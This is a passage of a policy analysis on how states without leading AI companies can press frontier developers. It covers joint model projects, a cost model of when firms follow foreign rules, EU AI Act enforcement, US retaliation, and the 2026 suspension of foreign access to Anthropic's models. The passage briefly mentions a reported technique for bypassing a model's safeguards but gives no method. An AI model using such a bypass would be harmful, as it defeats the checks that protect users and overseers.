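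The comparison also can't show how often brokerage works, because Tran chose three technically capable countries that she regards as successful and none that tried and failed. She calls the study an initial exploration, says it doesn't offer a full causal theory, and notes that it gives little attention to the EU and companies.

A broker can succeed only if both superpowers want an agreement and let the broker see enough to judge whether they are keeping it. If Wilkinson and colleagues are right about China, it wouldn't let any broker see that much. The comparison with medicines has the same weakness, because a drug regulator can withhold approval until it sees the trial data, while Singapore couldn't make either superpower disclose anything.

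A country can also host talks, a lighter role that requires no inspection. Chatham House suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as places where governments could open private channels during an AI-related cyber crisis. These channels would be particularly useful if direct talks between the United States and China stalled. The two countries said in May 2026 that they would reopen their dialogue on AI safety. A host would learn of developments early and might be able to suggest a compromise, but it would have no right to impose one.

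### A frontier model owned by several countries

The remaining theory is that countries without leading AI companies could gain leverage by developing frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argues that a partnership of mid-sized economies could do this. It says a country without its own frontier model must either depend on American or Chinese AI, whose owners may restrict access, or limit its use of AI and fall behind. It proposes that the partners share the cost of training, because separate national models would duplicate it.

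Proponents of a partnership between such countries cite projections that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of machines will cost $20.6 billion. Several governments could afford that together. The partners would also pool specialised data and recruit scientists. Proponents say that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That number includes people who left for American companies years ago, so it indicates how many the partnership might approach rather than how many would join.

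The authors don't think the partnership needs to match American spending. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier for less money, and expect the partners to gain from new methods and a narrower focus. The finished model would guarantee members access and give them "valuable cards" in future negotiations.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, worked out a much larger bill after the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 in June. His rough total is $500 billion over four years, made up as follows:

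| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and secure data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to win over voters, industries and regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies and their teams | $25 billion |
| Rented machines and public supercomputers until the new centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
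| Use of foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centres and that his figures could be well off, though he trusts their order of magnitude. The two estimates differ partly because Abecassis and colleagues price only one leading training run and one cluster, while Leicht also tries to price the continuous research that they acknowledge is needed to stay at the frontier. He considers the famously low training costs of some Chinese models misleading because they leave out earlier experiments and the computing that a developer's own AI agents use. He reports that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent a single cluster.

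The two sides disagree most about whether there is a cheaper way to build frontier models. Leicht thinks there might be, but that an American developer with more computing power would probably find it first. He would therefore copy the method that already works and pay its full price. He also thinks a partnership that ended up a few months behind the leaders would be a poor investment. Its models wouldn't protect anyone if Washington cut off access to the best ones, and if Washington kept access open, importing would be cheaper.

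He worries more about members leaving than about money. He compares the sum with special debt packages Germany has taken on before, and it would be divided among many countries. But Washington could offer Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls to leave, and he isn't sure Britain would refuse. He doesn't expect Japan or South Korea to be reliable members either, which leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely core. To hold them together, he suggests that each commit most of its contribution at the start, in a form it can't take back.

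The partnership would also have to buy its chips from an American company, Nvidia, and Washington could forbid the sale. Leicht proposes what he calls a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped the chips, the partners would withhold lithography machines and raw materials, and memory chips too if Japan and South Korea had joined. He thinks this threat is more likely to work than most because the demand is small. Washington would only have to allow a profitable trade to continue, and Nvidia would have a strong incentive to lobby for it. But the partners would use up their best bargaining asset to protect the project and would have nothing left to demand safety tests with.

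Leicht invites readers to take the essay either as a plan or as proof that the idea is hopeless, and he concludes that "in the real world, none of this will happen". If the project did go ahead, its members would have a developer they could inspect and give orders to. They would still have no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic, though they might bargain with them from a stronger position. Some safety advocates also worry that the project would add another competitor to the race.

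### What a small state without data centres can use

A small state in the strict case has no scarce input to withhold, so it has no leverage under the theory of bottlenecks. It could help pay for a jointly built model but not shape it. Under Leicht's proposal, countries outside the core would pay for guaranteed access but would not get full voting rights. Such a country would depend on Brussels, Ottawa and Canberra instead of Washington. They might be more reliable suppliers, but they would still make the decisions.

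A country can use its position as a buyer without joining a coalition. Kenya, for example, could pass a market-access rule or ask for incident reports in its next government contract. The request has to be light enough that the developer would rather agree than leave, which probably rules out a new safety test but may allow a duty to notify the government of a breach. A country acting alone can also serve as a broker, at least by hosting talks, which doesn't require chips. But both superpowers have to accept the invitation, and a country without skilled evaluators couldn't go on to certify a model.

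Anything more ambitious requires partners. Several small states that buy together under one set of terms are harder to ignore than any one of them alone, provided none drops the terms in exchange for a discount. Kenya, the EU, Britain and Japan already belong to a network through which governments share information about AI risks, though its founders didn't design it for political action. A country could also benefit from ECFR's club without joining it, because it could buy from a third supplier when an American or Chinese company refused its conditions.

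## Whether AI companies change their models to meet a foreign rule

A developer that faces a new rule abroad can leave that market, follow the rule everywhere, follow it only in that market, or ignore it and risk punishment. A simple model of this choice shows which option is best for the developer, and why a large market isn't enough to change what a developer does in other countries.

Let r be the yearly profit the developer makes in the market. Following the rule worldwide costs g. Following it only in that market costs v, which may pay for a separate version of the model or just for separate paperwork. The expected penalty, p, is the chance of punishment multiplied by what the punishment would cost. The options are then worth:

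- leaving: 0
- complying everywhere: r − g
- complying only in that market: r − v
- defying the rule: r − p

The developer picks the option worth the most. Every option except leaving includes r, so the developer chooses the one with the smallest cost among g, v and p, and stays if that cost is below r. The Brussels effect appears when g is the smallest of the three and is below r. A bigger market makes leaving more expensive and may make the penalty heavier, but it doesn't make g smaller than v.

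*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* summarises similar conditions set by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect". One is "inelasticity", meaning that producers can't easily take their business elsewhere. The other is "non-divisibility", meaning that making a separate product for the regulated market is impossible or costs more than applying one standard everywhere.

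### A worked example

Suppose a rule requires developers to remove certain material from their training data and test their models before release. Suppose also that applying the rule worldwide costs $40 million a year, while keeping a separate model for one market costs $100 million a year (both figures are invented).

A small state brings the developer a profit of 5. The state can do little to a company with no local office, so the expected penalty is 1. Twenty such states together bring a profit of 100. The developer sees an even chance that they would shut it out for a year if it defied them, so the expected penalty is 50. The EU brings a profit of 2,000. The developer sees a 20 per cent chance of a fine of 600, which is 3 per cent of its turnover of 20,000, so the expected penalty is 120.

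| Option | Small state | Coalition of twenty | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Comply everywhere | −35 | 60 | 1,960 |
| Comply only there | −95 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Defy | 4 | 50 | 1,880 |

The developer refuses to comply with the small state's rule. When the coalition or the EU sets the rule, the developer complies and applies the changes everywhere, so customers in countries with no rule also get the cleaned and tested model.

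Either of two changes to the numbers removes this effect. If the developer can satisfy the rule locally for 10, perhaps by filtering the model's answers in that market, local compliance is worth 90 in the coalition and 1,990 in the EU. Both are worth more than complying everywhere, although the markets are as large as before. Alternatively, if a separate model still costs 100 but the chance of an EU fine falls to 5 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 30, and defying the EU is worth 1,970, slightly more than obeying it.

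The coalition's result would reverse if five of the twenty states dropped out. The profit at stake would fall to 75 and the expected penalty to 37.5, so the developer would make more money by defying the rule. The result also depends on all twenty adopting the same rule, because if each wrote its own, the developer would face each small state separately.

A small state acting alone does better with a light duty. Suppose it requires only notice after a security breach, giving notice costs the developer 2, and the state can raise the expected penalty to 3. Complying locally is then worth 3 to the developer and defying the rule is worth 2, so the developer gives notice. If the state instead kept the original rule and threatened a heavier penalty, the developer would leave.

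Only the extra cost of a rule matters in the model. A developer that already runs the required test, for its own reasons or because California requires it, has a g close to zero and will comply readily, so developers resist a foreign rule least when it requires little change from them.

### Whether a developer can comply one country at a time

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that v is usually low for AI. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that the GDPR spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data. Once they had paid for that, running a weaker system in other countries would have saved them nothing. With AI, the same trained model can serve every market while the risk assessments and disclosures around it differ. Once a provider has built the model, which is the expensive part, it can give European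 customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum.

Iradukunda, writing in October 2025 for the ILINA Program, takes the opposite view of the EU's Code of Practice. As Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument, the Code's safety measures all apply to the model itself, and adapting a model for each market costs so much that the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

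They disagree less than this suggests, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier general-purpose models. He accepts that EU demands to reduce risk may eventually force changes to such a model, and that they could affect practice elsewhere if the EU specifies them early enough. Leicht also thinks separate products cost too much. He objects because he expects Washington to defend the developer, which would keep p low.

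The Code partly supports Iradukunda. Signatories must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they go ahead with it. If the risks are too high, they must reduce them first, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that suitable measures can include filtering and cleaning the training data. A developer can't do that for Europe alone without training a second model. But it might instead add software that blocks dangerous answers, which it could switch on only for European users. How much the Code requires developers to change the model itself therefore depends on which measures the AI Office will accept as sufficient.

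Test results are hard to confine to one market. If OpenAI tests a model for the EU and finds that it helps with weapons, it knows the same is true of the model it sells in Nairobi. It could still sell the model there unchanged, but it could no longer claim not to know about the risk. A developer can also release the same model later in Europe than elsewhere, so that a slow test delays only European sales.

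Companies may use the same safety report in several countries if producing one version is cheaper than producing several. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, Christoph (2026) describes a compliance team that could write its first report under the Code for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators can use. He wants the EU to push companies towards the second choice by fixing what each report must contain, such as the model version tested, the evaluators' access and methods, and the hazards covered. A regulator in Canberra or Tokyo could then judge the test without repeating it. The company would not have to change its model, and the regulator would still need the developer or the EU to hand over the report.

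A rule can also spread when other governments copy it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written while the AI Act was still a proposal, calls this the de jure effect and voluntary compliance by foreign companies the de facto effect. Copying would help the EU in the model above, because each additional country with the same rule adds to the profit at stake. Few countries have copied the AI Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, singles out Peru and otherwise finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks.

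### What the EU requires and how it can enforce it

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model (including by attacking it as a hostile user might), reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. They can show that they have done so by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Ten of its twelve commitments are in the safety and security chapter, which concerns 5 to 15 companies worldwide, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

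Most of those companies have signed. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed, though it must still obey the Act. The European Commission has told companies that it will trust signatories more and send the others more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Companies can therefore sign to avoid some of these requests, so a signature alone doesn't show that a company has changed a model.

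The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has three main powers, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out in order of severity:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code.
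3. It can require a developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before using the second or third power, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities settle many cases in a similar way.

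The fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An order to withdraw a model could cost more than any fine. In the worked example, losing the EU market for a year would cost the developer 2,000, while the maximum fine is 600.

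The size of the penalty matters only if the developer thinks the Commission will impose it. The Commission told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 working on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a European think tank cited by Christoph, recommends that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The current staff could probably monitor a few developers closely, as Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, advises.

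Touzet expects the first three to six months of AI Act enforcement to set the tone for years, but the best precedent, the Digital Services Act, suggests a slower start. The Commission's powers over large online platforms under that law began in August 2023. It opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph still thinks they made platforms take the law more seriously. A first year without fines under the AI Act would therefore be weak evidence that the Commission doesn't intend to enforce it. The Commission has also been willing to fine an American company, announcing an €890 million penalty for Google under the Digital Markets Act, though President Trump responded with a threat.

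Developers get more time to bring older models into compliance with EU rules. For models released before August 2025, the deadline is August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A developer that leaves one of these models unchanged before then isn't defying the EU.

### South Korea's weaker penalty

South Korea's Framework Act on AI took effect in January 2026. A developer whose model falls under its safety rules must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for dealing with safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Large foreign providers without an office in South Korea must also appoint a representative there. This gives the ministry someone in the country to send orders to, which most countries without leading AI companies lack.

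The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Before the law took effect, the ministry announced that it would give companies at least a year before imposing any fines. A frontier developer could cover the maximum with a few minutes' revenue, so the expected penalty in the model is practically zero. If foreign developers comply, it is probably because they want Korean customers and good relations with the government, or because the duties resemble what they already do for the EU and California.

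The Act also leaves details to delegated legislation and non-binding guidelines. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, criticises this because the duties stay vague until the government fills them in. A developer can easily meet a vague duty by writing a general risk plan for Seoul, without changing a model. An order to rerun a particular test would be harder to meet with paperwork alone. South Korea has the legal contact that smaller states want, but that contact faces little risk under its law.

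### What foreign rules add to California's law

California already regulates most leading American developers. Its Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers, which it defines partly by revenue, to publish transparency reports and a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to notify the state of "critical safety incidents". It also protects employees who report dangers.

Leicht may be right that the EU's publication requirements add little, since a company that has written a safety framework for California can reuse much of it for the EU. The larger difference is that the EU's AI Office can then demand the evidence behind a safety claim, have its own experts evaluate the model and order the company to fix the problems they find. California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The EU's rules also have a lower compute threshold, so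 they cover developers that California's law doesn't.

The two laws also require reports of different incidents. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Gomez and others, which found that California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterpart in the EU's law. An event could therefore require a report in California but not in the EU, or the reverse. The comparison also found no duty in either law to report near misses, and no way to combine small related incidents that together amount to a serious one. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps in the laws of non-host states, which suggests that hosting the developers doesn't by itself produce better reporting.

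It is hard to credit the EU AI Act or California's SB 53 with a change in testing, because their requirements overlap with each other and with companies' own policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both published frameworks for dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act and almost two years before California passed SB 53. When either company tests a model for help with biological weapons today, it may be following its own policy, Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice at once. The EU's effect would be easiest to see if the AI Office rejected a test that met both the company's policy and Californian law.

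### When developers changed or withheld a product

The clearest early cases come from privacy law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, then the leading developer, to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

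OpenAI changed the service around ChatGPT and didn't have to train a new model to bring it back to Italy. It could confine most of the changes to Italy or Europe. The objection form comes closest to changing the model itself, because it could remove some people's data from future training, though a few missing records would hardly affect what a model can do. Italy also had an advantage over Kenya because it was enforcing a law that applied across the EU, which gave OpenAI reason to fear that other European regulators would follow.

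In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. When it published Llama 3.2 that September, it did not license the image-reading versions to people and companies based there. Its main complaint was about how the GDPR applies to training on Europeans' data, so the case doesn't show how companies respond to the AI Act.

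Meta's decision to withhold a Llama model from Europe shows that even a rich market can lose access to a model. Meta gave its Llama models away, so withholding one cost it little direct revenue, and it could easily treat Europe differently by adding a licence clause. A company that sells subscriptions to millions of Europeans would lose much more revenue by withholding a model. Non-host states that depend on free models may therefore have less leverage over the companies that publish them than over companies that charge.

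Italy's regulator announced its order, so its demands are on the public record. In Meta's case, the stated reason comes from the company, which makes it imperfect evidence. A company may blame regulators when it delays a product that isn't ready, or present a model change it made under pressure as its own idea. The AI Act's structured dialogues could make influence harder to judge, since a developer might agree to an extra test before the Commission issues any order. A short public record could then mean that the Commission had little influence, or that it resolved issues without needing an order.

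### What would settle the dispute

The best test would be an order to reduce a risk that the developer didn't want to address and that no host state had asked it to address. Suppose the AI Office examined a new model, found that it gave dangerous help with biological weapons, and required a fix. The developer's response would separate the competing views:

- If it retrained the model and sold the new version everywhere, Iradukunda would be right about the cost of splitting a model by market.
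- If it added a filter for European users and left the model alone elsewhere, Christoph's general argument would hold even for a frontier model.
- If Washington objected and the Commission dropped the order, Leicht's prediction would have passed a fair test.
- If the developer withdrew from the EU, the fix would have cost more than the market was worth to it.

Outside researchers could check part of this without the developer's help. They could send the service the same dangerous requests from Brussels, Nairobi and San Francisco, before and after the order, and compare the answers. New refusals only in Brussels would suggest a local filter. If refusals rose in all three cities, the researchers would still need to know whether the developer had changed the model or applied one filter worldwide, which its report to the AI Office should record. They would also need the dates of the order and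 of the developer's own decision, to rule out a fix the company had already planned.

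## What the United States and the companies can do in return

A country that wins a concession from a developer can still end up worse off if the company or its home government then takes away something more valuable. The US government can impose tariffs or diplomatic penalties, and either it or the developer can withhold the newest models. A developer can also withdraw a product from the country or build a promised data centre elsewhere.

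Only the extra loss that a demand causes counts against making it. If the US government would have restricted a model anyway, the country would have lost it even without making a demand.

### Tariffs and diplomatic penalties

In February 2025 President Trump told his officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines and rules burden American companies. The first big test was Canada's digital services tax, which took 3 per cent of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of the tax and threatened new tariffs. Two days later Canada cancelled the payment and promised to repeal the tax, and the talks resumed.

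Canada's parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sells well over C$500 billion of goods to the United States each year, so losing even 1 per cent of those sales would cost more than C$5 billion. Dropping the tax made sense on those numbers, but it did little to ease the trade dispute. Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods to 35 per cent in August, and in October he broke off talks again over an Ontario television advertisement. India also abolished its tax on online advertising in April 2025, and by the end of August most of its exports faced a 50 per cent US tariff, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil.

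The EU gave up less. In a joint statement of August 2025, it agreed not to introduce network usage fees for companies that send heavy internet traffic, but it kept its digital laws. Trump then threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against any country whose digital rules hurt American companies. When the EU fined X €120 million that December, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners from entering the United States. The EU did not withdraw the fine. The Commission had proposed in November to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, but this is weak evidence of a retreat, because European companies had also asked for a delay and the proposal left the main duties on general-purpose models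 in place.

Britain kept its digital services tax through its 2025 trade talks. In December Washington suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal, and its reported complaints included the tax and British food standards. South Korea promised in a joint fact sheet of November 2025 that its platform rules and network fees would not discriminate against American companies. The country's AI law still took effect on schedule in January. Days later Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korean goods to 25 per cent, but the reason he gave was that the National Assembly hadn't approved an investment deal.

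Brazil held out even after Washington imposed a penalty. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and Brazilian court orders against American social media platforms. In September Brazil's supreme court convicted Bolsonaro, and Brazil enacted a new law on children's safety online. Trump exempted coffee, beef and other foods from the extra tariff in November, when American shoppers were complaining about prices.

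These disputes were about taxes, competition and online speech. None began with a demand that a developer test a frontier model, so they mainly show how Washington reacts when a foreign law takes money from American companies or regulates what they publish. A duty that costs little to meet, such as reporting security breaches, gives those companies less reason to ask Washington for help. Trump also has less power to impose tariffs quickly, because the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency-powers law he had relied on doesn't authorise them. He can still use other trade laws, but these generally require an investigation first or limit how long the tariff lasts.

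A jointly built frontier model might provoke much more retaliation. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* lists the responses Leicht expects: sweeping tariffs, less intelligence sharing, a block on Nvidia chips and restricted access to American coding agents. That forecast is about a rival to American companies, so it doesn't apply to a request for test results.

### Who outside the United States received Claude Mythos Preview

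In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first partners, about 50 mostly American organisations, access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only organisation outside the United States known to have access until June, according to VietNamNet's *Thêm 150 tổ chức tại 15 quốc gia được sử dụng*, which draws on the Financial Times.

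At the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic rejected the claim that it was short of computing power, telling Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026), and said it was discussing further partners with the government.

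The expansion that followed was larger than the one the White House had opposed. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company looked for operators and software suppliers in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

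Anthropic didn't publish the list of countries included in its expansion of Claude Mythos access. The Financial Times named fourteen, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access worldwide, adds India and 14 other countries* (Arora, 2026) names Samsung, SK Telecom, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as reported recipients. A company such as Samsung could use the model to repair its own software, but its access didn't entitle the South Korean government to test the model or see the results.

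Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May after lobbying by the EU, but ENISA had to wait until September, when it received a later version, Mythos 5. European officials had travelled to San Francisco to negotiate. One unsettled question was how much of the European systems Anthropic could see while the model was working on them, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Anthropic also had to ask the US government for permission, as HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz* reports. By September there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but neither ENISA nor the British institute got it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

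### How Washington cut off foreign users

On 12 June, between the offer to ENISA and its delivery, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version for the public. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It also says its other models were unaffected, so the order apparently didn't cover Mythos Preview.

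The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned it about such weaknesses (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. About 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. Even then, foreign institutions didn't know whether they would get Mythos 5.

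This was a new kind of export control. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* points out that earlier American controls had mainly covered chips and the tools for making them. A country without data centres had little to lose from those controls, but it can lose access to a model that its banks or hospitals use every day.

In September the US government asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to stop giving Britain's institute new models before release. The administration argued that American authorities should be the first to test American companies' models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The companies reportedly didn't object. By 11 October Washington had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course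 on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kommersant dates the request to the end of September and says Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1 because of it. But Business Standard had reported on 10 September that the institute didn't have the model, so either officials had applied pressure earlier or Anthropic had another reason.

Washington and Anthropic don't appear to have punished the countries that regulate most. Seven of the fourteen countries on the June list belong to the EU, which has the strictest binding rules for frontier developers. Britain tests models by agreement and has no comparable law, yet it lost access for a time. The order of 12 June applied to every foreign user. Good relations helped a country get onto the list, but they didn't protect it once American officials became worried. By 30 November, Anthropic was offering a still newer version, Mythos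 5.2, to verified security teams in the US public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

### How the cost of a cut-off could change

The damage from losing access depends on what else a country can use. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) builds four scenarios from the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Fast progress and a large gap produce "Chokepoint World". The names of the other three scenarios suggest which combination of speed and gap each describes, and the two variables suggest how a country could bargain in each.

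| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What a country pressing a demand would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | A cut-off does serious harm within months, so only countries with something the United States needs can press hard. |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | A demand might cost the country its place among trusted users, but it has time to negotiate. |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | The country can change supplier, but a long dispute would delay changes its economy needs. |
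| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Cheap substitutes make a cut-off bearable, so the country can insist on its terms. |

Chokepoint World expects American security agencies to push for much tighter limits than those of June 2026. It advises countries to find a position in the supply chain or another form of interdependence that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. It considers such a position useful in almost every scenario and most valuable when AI threatens middle powers most. Chip suppliers can follow this advice, but Nigeria has no such position and would need many years to build one.

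A country may be in two of these worlds at once. ORF Middle East argues that open Chinese models are now good enough for most business tasks and cost far less than American ones. American models have little advantage in those tasks, so a government could risk losing an American supplier. Anthropic's Mythos had a large advantage in finding software flaws in spring 2026, although Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. A health ministry buying an office assistant therefore has more freedom to ask for contract conditions than a cyber agency seeking access to Mythos.

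Winter-Levy and colleagues also advise governments to keep their options open. Forethought argues, however, that the more a country uses frontier AI, the more it costs companies to cut off that country's access. That helps the country when the company makes the decision, but in June Washington made it, and Anthropic temporarily lost its American customers as well as its foreign ones.

### When suppliers withhold services in wartime

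The risks of dependence are easiest to see in war, because a service interruption can make an operation fail. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships off Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the satellite internet service Starlink, had decided not to activate it there. Gupta (2026) stresses in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that Ukraine had no legal way to make him do so.

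Governments can also use private suppliers to apply pressure. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended its access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government programme. It restored both within about a week, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of the conflict zone at the White House's request. The company released some images case by case, but governments and journalists elsewhere lost a regular source of evidence about the war.

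Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows a service, lowers its accuracy or replaces the best model with an older one. The customer might not be able to tell this from a technical fault. She gives no case of a supplier doing this to a military customer, but buyers should still plan for the possibility.

Her older comparison is India's purchase of French Rafale fighter jets. France withheld the source code for the radar and other systems, so although India owns the aircraft, it needs French permission to make major changes, including adding its own weapons. Data centres on a country's own soil can also still be attacked, as Amazon's were when Iranian drones struck them in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the war.

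The wartime cases involve satellites, aircraft and cloud services rather than frontier models, and none was a response to AI safety demands. They matter because the same governments and companies supply AI. A defence ministry that relies on them may urge other ministries not to start a dispute over incident reports. Chatham House warns that countries that align with a superpower may have to accept its standards and rules even when their own public objects.

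### Withdrawn products

Withdrawing a product from a country puts pressure on both the company and the country, and recent cases have ended differently. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its app in South Korea while the country's privacy regulator was investigating it. Downloads resumed in April with a revised privacy policy. South Korea got a change in how the company handled its citizens' data, but Korean users who didn't already have the app went without it for about two months.

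Britain had less success with Apple. The government secretly ordered the company to provide access to users' stored encrypted data, and in February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from Britain. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, which would have affected Americans too. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order covering only British users, so it seems to have given up only the part of its demand that reached beyond its borders.

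When Apple launched a live translation feature for its earphones in September 2025, it left out the EU, blaming the work needed to comply with EU competition law. In November it announced that the feature would arrive there in December, although the EU hadn't changed the law. A company can use a delay like this to turn customers against a regulator, but lost sales give it a reason to end the delay.

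### Data centres as leverage for both sides

A country that wants a data centre may fear that a safety demand will lead the company to build it elsewhere. Such a response is harder to observe than a tariff. A company can abandon a site because of electricity prices, planning delays or a lack of finance, and it has an incentive to blame regulation if it is asking for looser rules.

Washington can interfere with these investments too, because sending most leading AI chips to some countries requires an American licence. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The law firm Dechert warns in *New AI Export Controls* (2026) that licensing problems could delay projects and reduce the revenue that lenders are counting on. The stated reason for the rule is the risk that chips will be diverted to places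 such as China. It doesn't appear to be a punishment for Brazil's many binding provisions on general-purpose AI, since the other four countries don't share Brazil's approach to regulation.

A company's investment plans also expose it to pressure from the host country. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions from an Australian parliamentary inquiry while both were waiting for approval of large data centres there. LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies said they would accept a legal duty to disclose breaches by their agents. Anthropic wants computing in Australia for its customers, and according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, it is also considering training its models there.

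The pending approvals gave the companies a reason to cooperate, but they may have had other reasons. OpenAI had just been criticised for telling Australia about a breach three months late, and a reporting duty requires little work. Australia would learn more about its leverage by asking for something more demanding, such as independent testing before a model's release.

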